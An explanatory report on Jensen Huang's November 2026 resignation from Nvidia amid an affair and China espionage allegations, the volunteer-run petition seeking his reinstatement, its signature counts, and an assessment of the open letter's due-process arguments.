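# The November 2026 petition to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's chief executive

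## Why did Jensen Huang leave Nvidia?

Jensen Huang, co-founder of the American chipmaker Nvidia, resigned as its chief executive in November 2026. He had just admitted being unfaithful to his wife, and news organisations had reported that US officials suspected a businesswoman close to him of spying for China. Supporters published an open letter on a volunteer-run website, Stand with Jensen, asking Nvidia's board to bring him back while an independent investigation took place. The board said on 17 November that it did not intend to do so. On 23 November, Nvidia announced that the directors had voted unanimously to reinstate Huang, who had been out of the job for twelve days.

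Nvidia designs graphics processors, chips that carry out many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first built them to draw video games, but they also turned out to be very well suited to training AI models, which takes the same kind of arithmetic on an enormous scale. Delaney (2026), in *This billionaire CEO just admitted to cheating on his wife*, citing the BBC, lists OpenAI and Meta among the AI developers that Nvidia supplies. Rival chips exist, but moving to them means reworking software that engineers have spent years tuning for Nvidia's. Nvidia's sales give some idea of how much AI developers depend on it. In the quarter it reported on 17 November, Nvidia took in $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of that came from data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run their models.

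Huang had led Nvidia since its founding in 1993, as it moved from games to AI. The company had no board chair in those 33 years. By the time he resigned, investors valued the company at around $4 trillion.

### From the first reports to the resignation

The story broke on 29 October, when the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a Chinese citizen had spied for Beijing. She had been a senior executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that buys Nvidia's chips and sells computing power to Chinese firms. The Times also reported that surveillance of her had revealed a close relationship with Huang. *Suspected Chinese intelligence asset gained access to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (Revell, 2026), published the same day, said that she and Huang had met several times, citing a report based on US officials. *Nvidia chief seen as target of China spy plot* (2026), an article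 on the trade site ChinaTechNews, said that, according to the Times, President Trump had been briefed on the intelligence and had chosen not to act on it.

The Republican leaders of three House committees asked Huang to explain his dealings with the businesswoman, according to TechSpot's *US officials say a Chinese businesswoman close to Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026).

On Sunday 8 November, Huang emailed Nvidia's staff. Nvidia published the email as *A Message to Our Company*, and *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang admits affair, board to launch investigation* (Mills, 2026) quoted from a draft that Axios had obtained. "I was unfaithful to my wife," Huang wrote. He apologised to his family and colleagues, said he was fully committed to Nvidia, and gave no sign that he meant to leave.

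The board opened an investigation the same day. In Nvidia's published statement, the directors said that a committee of independent directors would oversee the work with help from outside lawyers. They added that they had no reason to believe anyone had compromised national security or Nvidia's secrets, and that they had confidence in Huang. The investigation had barely begun, so those assurances reflect the board's attitude that Sunday and carry little weight as findings.

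On 10 November the independent directors hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting US Attorney for the Southern District of New York, and his firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, according to Nvidia. By then the matter was growing beyond Megaspeed. On 12 November, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* (Martin, 2026) described reported affairs with the Chinese executive and with an executive at Nvidia.

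Huang resigned as president, chief executive and board member, and the board accepted his resignation on Wednesday 11 November. The date comes from Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice that US public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, to report important events.

Nvidia announced Huang's departure on Thursday 12 November. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer since 2013, became interim chief executive and kept her finance job. The directors said they would look for a permanent successor both inside and outside the company. They also made Harvey Jones Nvidia's first chair. Jones had once run Synopsys, a maker of chip-design software, and had sat on Nvidia's board since 1993, as long as Huang had run the company.

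The announcement thanked Huang warmly and quoted Kress and Jones, but not Huang. Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026) cites two estimates of how far Nvidia's shares fell when trading opened, 14% from the Associated Press and 12% from NBC News. By midday the shares were down about 4%.

### What Huang admitted, and what officials alleged

Huang admitted less than some of the coverage suggests. He wrote in his email that he had been unfaithful, but not with whom, when, or whether there had been more than one relationship, and he did not mention Megaspeed. On the spying reports, he said he supported the investigation and would cooperate with it. Anyone who read the email alongside the Times article was likely to connect the infidelity with the spying reports, and journalists did. Inquisitr referred to allegations that "the woman involved" was a Chinese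 spy, which may be right but is not in the email.

Nvidia's directors said they were responding to reports that Huang had been "the target of a foreign intelligence effort". A target is someone a foreign intelligence service tries to exploit, with or without that person's knowledge, so calling Huang a target is not the same as accusing him of working for China.

The allegation against the businesswoman comes from officials the press has not named, and accounts of it differ. *Nvidia chief seen as target of China spy plot* repeats the Times's version, in which she had allegedly developed a "close relationship" with Huang and was sending information to Beijing. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *US intelligence believes Jensen Huang had romantic relationship with Chinese spy* goes further and describes a "honeypot operation", meaning the use of romance or sex to get close to a target. These are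 separate claims, because a person could be an intelligence source and a friend of Huang's without any romance, or could have had a romance with him that no intelligence service arranged.

The officials' belief is hard for a reader to assess because the grounds for it are not public. Those grounds may well have been good, since the officials were watching her, but intelligence agencies deal in probabilities and do not have to prove their conclusions to a court. The number of outlets carrying the story adds little, because many of them were repeating the Times report. Trump's reported decision to do nothing doesn't show whether the belief was right either. The Times attributed his decision to worry about disrupting Nvidia's chip sales, which were helping to drive the economy and the stock market, and about complicating trade with China. He might have held back for those reasons however strong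 the evidence was.

The closest thing to an official view came with Huang's reinstatement. Nvidia said on 23 November that the board had received input from "senior levels of the United States government" and was confident, on that basis, that his return posed no national security risk. This is a second-hand account from a company with a strong interest in the answer. It also covers only the risk of Huang's return, not whether the businesswoman was an agent. The directors said that their committee would complete its investigation.

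Nvidia mentioned no criminal charges in its announcements about Huang on 8, 10, 12 and 23 November. On 23 November, it referred to "ongoing government investigations and inquiries". Prosecutors may have filed charges that Nvidia did not mention, and the spying allegations remain unproven.

### Why a chipmaker's chief executive is a sensitive target

An affair would be less of a private matter at Nvidia than at most companies because of what Nvidia sells and who may buy it. Since 2022, as Delaney notes, US export controls have restricted China's access to the company's most advanced chips. The controls are meant to deny China the technology it would need to match or overtake the United States in AI.

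Such controls depend on knowing where a chip ends up. Nvidia can easily decline an order from Shanghai, but it is much harder to be sure what a buyer in Singapore does with the chips after delivery. Megaspeed was one such buyer, and its Chinese customers included the e-commerce group Alibaba. A Chinese firm that rents computing power from abroad can use a chip without importing it. US authorities have been investigating whether advanced chips were diverted and physically shipped into China.

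Delaney cites the Times as reporting that Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips over two years. The $2 billion in the Tom's Hardware headline is the value of the chips Megaspeed is accused of smuggling. At the rate of its latest quarter, Nvidia sells $4.8 billion worth of products in about four days, so it hardly needed Megaspeed's business. But that many chips provide a lot of computing power, which would be valuable to a country under export controls.

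A foreign intelligence service with a friend close to Huang could benefit without stealing a blueprint, because a chief executive knows which products are coming and who has ordered them, and has a fair idea of how strictly the company checks its customers. Anyone able to expose a secret relationship could also use that threat to ask for favours.

The undisclosed relationship also raised questions about policy. *Nvidia chief seen as target of China spy plot* reports that Huang successfully lobbied the second Trump administration to roll back tighter limits on sales to China. When officials were considering a ban, Huang and his wife travelled to Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida estate, to argue against it. He also negotiated an arrangement that gives the US government a 25% stake in certain chips that it lets Nvidia sell there. Huang had an ordinary commercial motive, since China is a huge market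 that any chief executive in his place would have wanted to sell to. But officials who had heard his case for looser rules now had reason to wonder who else had been talking to him, which is very hard for outsiders to establish when a relationship is undisclosed.

### The missing reason

Newspapers had already reported all this, at least in outline, when the board declared its confidence in Huang on Sunday 8 November. But three days later it accepted his resignation.

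Nvidia gave no reason at the time in either its announcement or its SEC filing, and Daily Pioneer's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026) remarked on the absence. SEC rules require a company to describe the circumstances when a director resigns over a disagreement about how the company operates, or when shareholders or fellow directors remove a director for cause. Huang was a director, and Nvidia described no such circumstances, so on paper he resigned in the ordinary way. The filing cannot show whether anyone pressed him to go, as boards often do in private. Later, the open letter called his exit a removal, and Jones offered the board's own explanation.

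Better evidence came on Friday 4 December, when Nvidia told the SEC that it could not file its quarterly report on time, the first such failure since 2006. It cited the board's investigation of Huang and a former executive, and disclosed a "material weakness" in its internal controls. This means that a significant error in the accounts could go undetected, not that the accounts are wrong. Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026) summarises the notice, in which Nvidia attributed the weakness to senior managers who had failed to set the right tone and had not reported their relationships as company policy requires.

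Nvidia itself admitted to a regulator that managers had kept relationships from it, and companies do not make such admissions lightly. The reports of a relationship inside Nvidia are therefore better supported than the spying claims. Nvidia was under scrutiny from several sides when it made the admission. footnoted*'s *Nvidia breaks its cycle…* (2026) notes that the Wall Street Journal had reported an SEC investigation of the company in mid-November. MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed* (2026) says that Huang had testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. Combs (2026), in *Nvidia misses SEC filing deadline due to issues with 'internal control'*, reported that the company cited that testimony as a factor in the 10-Q delay.

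Undisclosed relationships within the company probably did more to end Huang's first tenure than the spying allegation did. The directors already knew of that allegation when they backed him on 8 November. By the 12th there were also reports of a relationship with an Nvidia executive, and when the board reinstated him, it specifically said that it was now satisfied with his "candor". This inference rests on the order of events and on a notice written more than three weeks after he resigned. The directors may also have learned something about Megaspeed in those three days that they have not made public.

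## Who started the petition, and how did it spread?

People on social media began sharing the Stand with Jensen website on Friday 13 November, according to MIT Technology Review, as summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia had announced Huang's resignation the day before. On Monday morning the site's counter showed more than 179,000 signatures, and the people behind the site had still not given their names.

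### The organisers

The campaign describes itself as the independent work of Nvidia's partners, shareholders, and current and former employees, and says that neither Nvidia nor Huang endorses it, according to Evertiq's *Open letter demands Nvidia’s board bring back Jensen Huang* (2026). Fathima Zahra H calls the site volunteer-run in *Elon Musk and over 43,000 sign open letter seeking Jensen Huang’s return*. Evertiq notes that the organisers' names are not public. There is also no public information about who paid for the site.

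If the organisers are employees, as they say, their anonymity is understandable, because campaigning openly against the board is risky at work. But it also means that outsiders cannot verify the campaign's description of itself, and a single investor hoping for a higher share price could have put up the same page.

Elon Musk announced on X that he was signing the petition. The Express Tribune's *Elon Musk, tech leaders sign petition to reinstate Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026) quotes his post in full: "A petition is underway to reinstate Jensen and I'm signing it too." Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk signs petition to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO* reproduces the post with the handle @yunta_tsai at the start, which makes it easy to mistake that user for the petition's founder. The handle appears because Musk was replying to that user.

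*超8.5万人签署公开信希望黄仁勋回归英伟达* (覃, 2026), a report for the finance channel of the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, describes what Musk was replying to. @yunta_tsai, a senior engineer at Tesla who used to work at Nvidia, had written that good GPU engineers were in even greater demand than machine-learning engineers and very hard to replace, and that Nvidia would not be what it is without Huang's vision. In this account, Musk brought up the petition, and nothing in the exchange suggests that @yunta_tsai started or shared it.

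Two other appeals under way that Friday add to the confusion. Nvidia's staff were discussing Huang's return in an internal "suggestion box". Lilly (2026) reported that morning, in *NVIDIA Staff Rally For Jensen's Return In Internal Post Topping 1,600 Comments*, that one post there had drawn over 1,600 comments. Slashdot's *Nvidia Employees Petition For Jensen Huang's Return* (2026) passed on WIRED's report about the same post, under a headline that makes the post sound like the public petition. In the other appeal, two investors, Brad Gerstner and Gavin Baker, wrote to the board.

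Musk's post did not name a website, and Tom's Hardware said it was unclear which petition he had signed. He most likely meant Stand with Jensen, which listed him among its signers, because he almost certainly could not have signed a post inside Nvidia.

The internal post may still have been connected to the website. Employees who wanted Huang back had found one another by Friday morning, and some of them could have then built a public version. That would fit the campaign's description of itself, but there is no direct evidence for it.

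### How signing worked

Signers entered their name and said whether they were current Nvidia employees, former employees, shareholders or other supporters. They could also add a job title and a message. The Korea Daily's *Jensen Huang — Online Petition to Reinstate Ex-Nvidia CEO Surpasses 110,000 Signatures* (2026) quotes a message from a senior engineer, who named Huang's leadership as one of the main reasons for joining the company.

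The site displayed a running total and a count for each of the four groups. The most precise figures come from 曾 (2026), *挺黃仁勳復職連署破12萬筆！*, an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. The four group counts add up to exactly the total of 127,262, so the site counted each signer in only one group, even an employee who also owned Nvidia shares.

覃 reports that, according to a notice on the site, signers filled in their own details and nobody verified their identity. 曾 writes that someone signed in the name of the businesswoman at the centre of the spying allegations, and that there was no way to tell who it was. The organisers admitted that people had used other people's names and entered false information. They said they had begun deleting suspicious entries and were trying to stop malicious users from adding fake ones in bulk.

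The counter shows how many entries the organisers had received and not yet deleted. One person could have made several of them.

### Musk's posts and the press

Musk posted his reply at about 20:51 UTC on Friday 13 November, shortly before 1 pm in California. That time comes from the post's web address, which contains an ID number that X generates from the time of posting.

Many journalists put Musk's support in their headlines. In Taiwan, 三立新聞網's *輝達員工求黃仁勳回歸！連署破2.5萬人 馬斯克衝第一、超多大咖全簽了* (2026) reported between 23,000 and 25,000 signatures on 14 November, the lowest and probably the earliest counts on record. It described Musk as the first to sign, although he had written that he was signing "too". In Hong Kong, 星島頭條's *黃仁勳辭職* (2026) also presented him as leading the way.

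The story also spread between news sites. TechRadar's *'Jensen deserves due process, not mob justice'* credits VideoCardz, a site about graphics cards, with noticing the petition. The Indian entertainment site Gulte reported that the petition had reached 100,000 signatures, or one lakh, in *1 Lakh Signatures For 'Bring Back CEO Jensen' Petition* (Kumar, 2026). The New Indian Express followed on Sunday with *Over 132,000 sign petition demanding Jensen Huang’s reinstatement at NVIDIA* (2026).

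Musk kept posting about Nvidia. He shared a post about the make-up of the board and added, with a facepalm emoji, that these were the people making decisions for what was once the world's most valuable company. On Saturday he wrote about Nvidia's suppliers, saying that many of the company's deals were "a handshake with Jensen, not a written contract" and that some would be lost without Huang. Inquisitr's *Huang return petition counts Musk among 115,000-plus signers, TechCrunch reports* (2026) quotes that post.

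### How fast the count rose

The dated counts run from Saturday 14 November to the morning of Monday 16 November, when Lilly (2026), in *Call It A Comeback?*, gave the highest total. The table gives their times in UTC, which in November is five hours ahead of New York, eight ahead of California and eight behind Taiwan and China. Only 覃 and 曾 say exactly when they read the counter. "By" marks the time an article appeared, and its author may have checked the counter some hours earlier.

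| Time (UTC) | Signatures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 14 Nov, by 05:23 | over 36,000 | 星島頭條 |
| 14 Nov, by 06:42 (if the page uses Indian time) | about 43,000 | Fathima Zahra H |
| 14 Nov, 13:03 | over 85,000 | 覃 |
| 14 Nov, by 19:31 | over 100,000 | Kumar |
| 14 Nov, by 23:54 | over 115,000 | Inquisitr, citing TechCrunch |
| 15 Nov, 02:00 | 127,262 | 曾 |
| 15 Nov, probably by 06:39 | 133,326 | The New Indian Express |
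| 15 Nov, evening in Europe | over 150,000 | Evertiq |
| 16 Nov, by 15:12 | over 179,000 | Lilly |

The New York Times also put the total at just under 100,000 on Saturday morning, American time, which fits between the third and fourth rows.

The 133,326 figure is hard to place in time because the page gives 6:39 am without a time zone. The time is more likely UTC than Indian time. If it were Indian time, the newspaper would have seen the higher number almost an hour before 曾 saw the lower one. The organisers were deleting entries, so the count could have fallen, but they would have had to remove more than 6,000 names in that hour.

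Signing was fastest in the first night. Between 05:23 and 13:03 UTC on Saturday the counter rose by about 49,000, or 6,400 an hour. The true rate may have been higher, because the starting figure comes from 星島頭條, which updated its article at 08:15 and could have taken the figure then. Over the next 13 hours, starting on Saturday morning in America, the counter rose by about 42,000, or 3,300 an hour. Over the 37 hours after that, to Monday morning, it rose by about 52,000, or 1,400 an hour. The pace seems to have held fairly steady after dropping on Sunday, since the counter took about 20 hours to go from Evertiq's 150,000 to 179,000.

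The petition grew fastest from about 9:30 p.m. on Friday to 5 a.m. on Saturday in California, which was Saturday afternoon and evening in Taiwan and China. If most signers had been American, the rate should have risen when they woke, but it fell by half. Many signers were probably in Asia, where newspapers and broadcasters were already covering the petition. Huang was born in Taiwan and is a celebrity there. But an automated script would also have kept running through the American night, and the totals alone are not enough to rule that out. Deletions would have slowed the later growth too.

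The counts in the table all come after Musk's Friday post, so there is no earlier rate to compare them with. Even if the first 36,000 people all signed after he posted, that is about 4,200 an hour, well below the overnight rate. His post probably gave the petition its first large audience, and the news coverage, much of it about him, then brought in many more people. He posted about suppliers on Saturday at around 14:37 UTC, when signing was already slowing, and this did not restore the earlier pace.

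### Different totals on the same day

News organisations reported at least five signature totals on Monday 16 November. These included 175,000 from TechRadar, 177,000 from Al Jazeera, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Joins Petition Urging Nvidia to Restore Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026), more than 178,000 from Reuters, according to EconoTimes' *Campaign Calls for Jensen Huang’s Return as Nvidia CEO After Resignation* (2026), and more than 179,000 from Lilly. The totals differ because they were taken from a live counter at different times. At 1,400 signatures an hour, the count would rise from the lowest total to the highest in less than three hours.

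The fifth total, MIT Technology Review's "more than 115,000", was well out of date, as the counter had passed that number on Saturday afternoon. Tom's Hardware printed both 91,000 and 130,000 in one article on Sunday, presumably because someone updated one figure and missed the other.

Lilly's figure of 179,000, published at 10:12 on Monday morning in New York, is the last dated count on record. It is safer to use than the total of "nearly 200,000", which no dated count confirms. The larger number may have been accurate by 17 November, the day the board gave its answer, since at Monday's pace the counter would have reached 200,000 early that day.

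## What did the open letter ask for, and how sound was its case?

Everyone included in the signature count had signed the same open letter to Nvidia's board. Musk wanted Huang back because of his deals with suppliers. The organisers argued mainly from fairness. They feared that the directors had ended a 33-year career because of a suspicion.

### The demands

The open letter asked Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang while an independent investigation took place, give him a fair hearing, and promptly tell the public its decision and the evidence for it. These demands were reported by the Indian news agency ANI in *Over 1.32 lakh sign petition to reinstate Jensen Huang as NVIDIA CEO* (2026), published by webindia123.

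The organisers left the board one way to avoid reinstating Huang, but reports of it differ. According to ANI, the directors could keep him out if they had clear evidence that his removal served the company's interests. Evertiq gives nearly the same condition, that his departure was in Nvidia's best interests. In 曾's Chinese summary, the board had to give sufficient reason why he was unfit to continue leading the company. That is a harder test, because directors can decide that a capable chief executive has become a liability. The two English versions agree and are probably closer to the original.

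According to Evertiq, the organisers asked the board to disclose the scope, independence and expected timeline of its investigation, and to let Huang respond before it made a final decision. The directors had opened the investigation on 8 November and hired Joon Kim to run it two days later, before anyone was sharing the website. Some reports made it sound as if the organisers were asking the board to start one. Fathima Zahra H, for example, lists "launching an independent investigation with a clear timeline" among the demands.

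This was a reasonable request. The small news site YAC News had raised similar doubts on 13 November in *Nvidia board dismissed national security risks before investigating Jensen Huang* (2026). Nvidia had published no terms for the investigation, the directors had vouched for Huang before they hired anyone to investigate him, and Harvey Jones, the new chair, sat on the committees that handle such matters. Not all of this suggests unfairness to Huang, since directors who had publicly backed him had, if anything, a motive to find him blameless.

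Outsiders also could not tell in mid-November whether the investigation covered more than Nvidia had announced. The company had described it as a response to reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted Huang, which is a different subject from his relationships with employees. By 4 December, Nvidia was telling the SEC about an investigation of Huang and a former executive, so the lawyers were by then looking at more than the first announcement described.

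The campaign later added to its demands. On 22 November, with the petition's counter past 200,000 signatures, the organisers gave the board until the end of the month to respond, according to the Taiwanese outlet SETN's report *不滿輝達董事會逼退黃仁勳！挺黃連署衝破20萬人 下通牒11/30前給交代*. They also wanted Nvidia to stop looking for a new chief executive and add three directors elected by shareholders. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November.

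### The argument

Put in order, the organisers' reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. The board removed Huang, or pressed him into resigning.
2. It acted on suspicion of the businesswoman and on his association with her, and it has shown nobody any evidence that she was a spy.
3. Holding a leader to account takes evidence, a fair hearing and a reasoned decision, and Huang got none of them.
4. A leader who loses his job in this way should have it back until the facts are known, unless the board can show that his departure serves the company.
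5. The board has not shown this.

Therefore the board should reinstate Huang while an independent investigation establishes the facts.

The conclusion follows if all five steps hold. Some hold much better than others.

### Did the board remove him?

Nvidia has always described Huang's exit as a resignation. Inquisitr quotes the organisers as being "concerned that Jensen was removed without meaningful due process". CBS News' *Petition to bring back Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO* quotes a more careful passage, in which they argued that he "may have been forced out", and "without even a few days to make his case".

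The organisers were right to write "may", since they are unlikely to have known what Huang and the directors had discussed in private, but the word makes their argument depend on a guess. If Huang chose to resign, he also gave up the chance of a hearing, and nobody wronged him. *Fuck This Bullshit*, an anonymous parody of the campaign with its own open letter, makes this objection, noting that the organisers wrote "removed" while the company's filing records a resignation.

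Supporters did not accept that the filing settled the matter. The investor Balaji Srinivasan called the board's action a coup without legitimacy, SETN reports. "Coup" is a strong word for directors using a power they plainly have, but he was probably right that Huang did not simply decide to leave. Even three critics of Huang's return, Tian, Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Stephen Henriques, write in *Nvidia's board ousted Jensen Huang for a "lack of candor"* (Tian 2026) that he stepped down under pressure from the board. The same article reports that Jones told employees the directors had acted over Huang's personal conduct and lack of candour, grounds they would not have needed if he had simply resigned.

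Jones had also told financial analysts that Huang resigned voluntarily. Both accounts can be true if Huang learned that the directors had lost confidence in him and agreed to resign. So the organisers' phrase "may have been forced out" was a good guess, and better than the unqualified "removed".

The complaint about time is only partly fair. Huang resigned three days after the investigation opened, but he had access to the board deciding his future because he sat on it. He also had almost two weeks to answer the first reports about the businesswoman. He had much less time to respond about the alleged relationships with employees. According to the timeline on *Fuck This Bullshit*, which links to news reports, the press began describing those on 11 November, the day the board accepted his resignation. The directors may have raised them with him earlier. If they did not, he had a real grievance,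 but the organisers seem to have left those allegations out.

### Spying and conduct

According to Evertiq, the organisers wrote that nobody had shown them evidence that the woman was working for a foreign intelligence service. They were right, but almost nobody else had been shown any either. Governments rarely publish the grounds for such suspicions, because doing so can reveal how they watch people. The lack of public proof does not make the allegation false or indicate what the directors had seen. The parody's writer, who had not seen the evidence either, attributed this lack of proof to an unfinished investigation and did not consider it a reason to reinstate Huang.

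Evertiq also quotes the letter's main principle: "Suspicion or association alone is not a sufficient basis for ending Jensen's leadership." Many people would agree, but the principle counts against the board only if it acted on suspicion or association alone. The directors probably gave more weight to the reported relationships inside Nvidia, since they had backed Huang after learning of the spying allegation.

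Evertiq, ANI, Fathima Zahra H and 曾 all summarise the letter's reasoning, but none mentions a passage about employees or Nvidia's code of conduct. The only relationship they mention is the one with the businesswoman. The organisers could have addressed the subject, because the first reports of an affair at Nvidia had appeared before the website began to spread. They may have thought the reports too thin to answer, or wanted to spare the employees. The subject was also awkward for a campaign whose slogan was that Huang deserved "due process, not mob justice".

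Critics began with the conflict of interest, which the organisers had passed over. *What a tiny chorus of the 'Bring Back Jensen' tech bros gets wrong* (George, Sonnenfeld, Henriques and Tian, 2026) points out that personal relationships count as a conflict of interest under Nvidia's code of conduct, and that a letter from Huang introduces the code. A subordinate may find it hard to refuse the boss or to end an affair with him, and colleagues who hear about it will wonder whether promotions were earned. George and his co-authors say that the boards of McDonald's, Intel and Nestlé all removed chief executives over relationships with employees. Tian and his co-authors add Boeing, which had brought Harry Stonecipher back to restore its code of conduct and removed him in 2005 over a consensual affair that broke it.

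Even if investigators proved that the businesswoman had never worked for Beijing, the directors would still need to know whether Huang had a romance with a senior executive of a company that was buying billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips, and whether he had told anyone. Customers compete for those chips, so a rival buyer would have good reason to ask whether the relationship had influenced who received them first. The directors would also need to know whether he had a relationship with someone who reported to him and kept it from the company. Huang could therefore be in breach of rules that Nvidia applies to its most junior staff, even if the spying allegation were disproved.

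Some supporters had an answer to this. One, whom George and his co-authors quote anonymously, wrote that Huang's "marital indiscretions" were a matter for him, his wife "and a reprimand from the board". That is a reasonable defence of adultery, since few shareholders want directors policing marriages. It works less well for an affair with a subordinate or a customer, where the company has an interest of its own. A supporter who accepts a reprimand also accepts that the conduct was the board's business, and disagrees only about the penalty. The supporter has a case there, because losing a founder of Huang's ability would do Nvidia serious harm for the sake of enforcing a rule. But a lighter penalty would teach employees that the company makes exceptions for people who are valuable enough.

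Huang did not take the supporter's line. In his November email to staff, which Nvidia published, he wrote that there was "no excuse" for what he did. On 17 November he went further in a post on X, which Hanson quotes in *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback*: "I did not live up to the standards expected of everyone at NVIDIA". He thus accepted that the company's standards applied to him and that he had failed to meet them, though he gave no details and did not confess to any particular relationship at work. The petition, meanwhile, was still presenting him mainly as the victim of an unproven suspicion about someone else.

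SETN reports that by 22 November the organisers had begun accusing the board of failing to follow the code of conduct. The complaint may have been fair on procedure, but it was risky for the campaign, because if the directors must follow the code in how they treat Huang, he must follow it too, including its provisions on personal relationships.

### Does a company owe its chief executive due process?

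Huang was not denied due process in the legal sense that most Americans would recognise. The constitutional right to due process restrains governments, and Nvidia is a private company. Most employment in the United States is "at will", so an employer can end it at any time and for almost any reason, without a hearing, unless a contract or a specific law provides otherwise. A board that has lost confidence in its chief executive can look for another without first proving anything to him.

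The organisers were making a moral claim, and it should be judged as one. "But accountability requires evidence, a fair hearing, and a reasoned decision," they wrote, as quoted by ANI. People who hear only one side make mistakes, and the accused often knows something that nobody else does. A company also has a selfish reason to listen, because employees who see the founder removed in three days without explanation may well wonder how the directors would treat them.

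The value of a hearing depends on what is in dispute. Huang had already admitted to infidelity, so he did not need a hearing on that. He could have described his dealings with the businesswoman, but he could not have settled whether she was an agent, because a competent agent would not have told him. A hearing would have helped him most with the alleged relationships at Nvidia, because he could have addressed whether they happened, when, and whether he had disclosed them. These allegations are therefore the strongest reason for a hearing, but accounts of the letter do not mention them.

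It isn't known whether the directors questioned Huang before he resigned. Hanson reports that Jones told analysts the resignation came "after disclosure" of behaviour inconsistent with the code of conduct, but Jones did not specify who had disclosed it to whom. If Huang told the directors himself, he had a chance to give his account. In his post on X, he wrote that he had created problems for the board and offered to come back if the directors decided that this was best for Nvidia. He did not complain of unfair treatment, but he had good reason to be polite to the people who could reinstate him, so his silence is only weak evidence that he thought the process fair.

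The petition also appeals to Huang's long service. SETN's headline, *「30年值得一個交代」馬斯克帶頭連署挺黃仁勳回歸 員工股東湧破16萬人*, begins with a phrase meaning "30 years deserve an explanation". The organisers conceded that 33 years of leadership "do not place anyone above accountability", and the parody's writer called that a good sentence and suggested that they should have stopped there. Long service earns a person some patience and courtesy, but it has no bearing on whether he broke a rule, and a chief executive who has run a company since its founding has had more time than anyone to learn the rules.

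As for "mob justice", nine directors or so meeting in private are not a mob.

The phrase makes more sense as a complaint that the board gave in to newspapers and public outrage. Some of Huang's supporters did accuse it of yielding to pressure, according to the New York Times, as relayed by Inquisitr, and the speed of events makes that plausible. But a petition is also a form of public pressure, as the parody's writer pointed out, and an odd remedy for a board that yields to such pressure too easily.

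### Who should have to prove what?

The organisers put the burden of proof on the board, arguing that Huang should be reinstated unless the directors could justify his absence. Criminal courts similarly require the prosecution to prove its case, and accept that some guilty people will go free because imprisoning an innocent person is much worse.

The consequences of a mistake are different for a chief executive. If the directors wrongly keep Huang out for six months, Nvidia loses his leadership and he suffers an injustice, but they can still bring him back. Nobody can recover secrets that leak if they wrongly reinstate him while a foreign service is exploiting him. Governments resolve doubts about security clearances in favour of security for the same reason. Huang's supporters, who thought him irreplaceable, would reply that his absence could also do lasting damage. That is a serious argument,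 but it concerns Nvidia's interests rather than what Huang is due.

The organisers' own exception also concerns Nvidia's interests. The board could meet it by showing that Huang had broken the code of conduct, or that he had misled directors and they could no longer rely on his word. The directors would not have to prove that he or anyone else had done anything wrong involving China, the allegation the organisers were keenest to rebut.

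The organisers' real addition was the demand that the board show its evidence in public. There are good reasons not to publish all of it, since it might identify employees who never asked for attention, and lawyers would warn against releasing it during government investigations. Briefly stating the reason for the resignation carries far less risk. Nvidia gave no reason when it announced the resignation, but Jones gave one in a single sentence five days later. The demand for an explanation was the soundest part of the organisers' case.

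### Reinstatement before the inquiry

In the parody's sharpest objection, its writer argues that due process means investigating before deciding, and that the organisers wanted the decision first.

The signers could reasonably reply that the board had itself acted before the facts were established, by accepting Huang's resignation one day after hiring Kim. Reinstatement would restore the earlier position until the facts were known, without passing judgment on Huang. Judges sometimes do the same when they freeze a disputed change until trial. But American courts usually require the person asking to show that he is likely to win and that waiting would cause him irreparable harm. Huang's admission of part of the conduct weakened the case on the first point, and the board's ability to rehire him later weakened it on the second.

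Reinstating Huang would not have been neutral either. Investigators would want to question his assistants, the executives who reported to him and the staff who dealt with Megaspeed about the man who ran the company and influenced their pay. That could make them careful even if Huang put no pressure on them. Employers often handle this by putting the person under investigation on leave, which keeps the job open without leaving him in charge. The organisers' three demands did not include that option. The investors Brad Gerstner and Gavin Baker came closer in a separate letter, urging the directors not to rush to replace Huang and to keep "all options on the table", including his return. That request is much easier to defend, because it does not require the board to trust him before it knows whether it should.

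The board reinstated Huang before the investigation had finished, though not quite in the way the organisers had proposed. Nvidia said that the directors voted after "a series of discussions and meetings with Mr. Huang", so he had something like a hearing before he got the job back. Tian and his co-authors still thought it wrong to reinstate him before the investigators had reported.

Those critics do not oppose every comeback. They supported the return of Steve Jobs to Apple and of Sam Altman to OpenAI, whose directors fired him in 2023 and took him back within days. They argue that departures over misconduct or dishonesty are different. Altman is an awkward example for them because OpenAI's directors said he was not "consistently candid", which is close to what Nvidia's directors held against Huang. The alleged relationships with subordinates are a clearer difference between the two cases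 than candour is.

### The national security objection

In an interview that accompanied CBS News' report on the petition, John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, called it outrageous not to see Huang's affair as a national security risk.

The organisers answered that suspicion and association are not enough. They could also cite the directors' assurances of 8 November, but those came before the investigation had found anything. The lack of proof of espionage did not remove the risk Moolenaar was talking about, because the secrecy itself left Huang open to pressure, whoever the businesswoman worked for.

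George and his co-authors take the objection further and argue that the businesswoman's status is irrelevant. They quote Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who accused Nvidia of a "culture of noncompliance" with the limits on chip sales to China. They also cite shipment records, reviewed by the Wall Street Journal, that link Megaspeed to nearly $12 billion in orders of advanced Nvidia chips for Chinese buyers between early 2024 and mid-2025. According to Culper Research, a firm that bets against companies' shares, Megaspeed's 2023 balance sheet showed only $33 million. If both figures are right, a careful supplier should have asked where the money came from.

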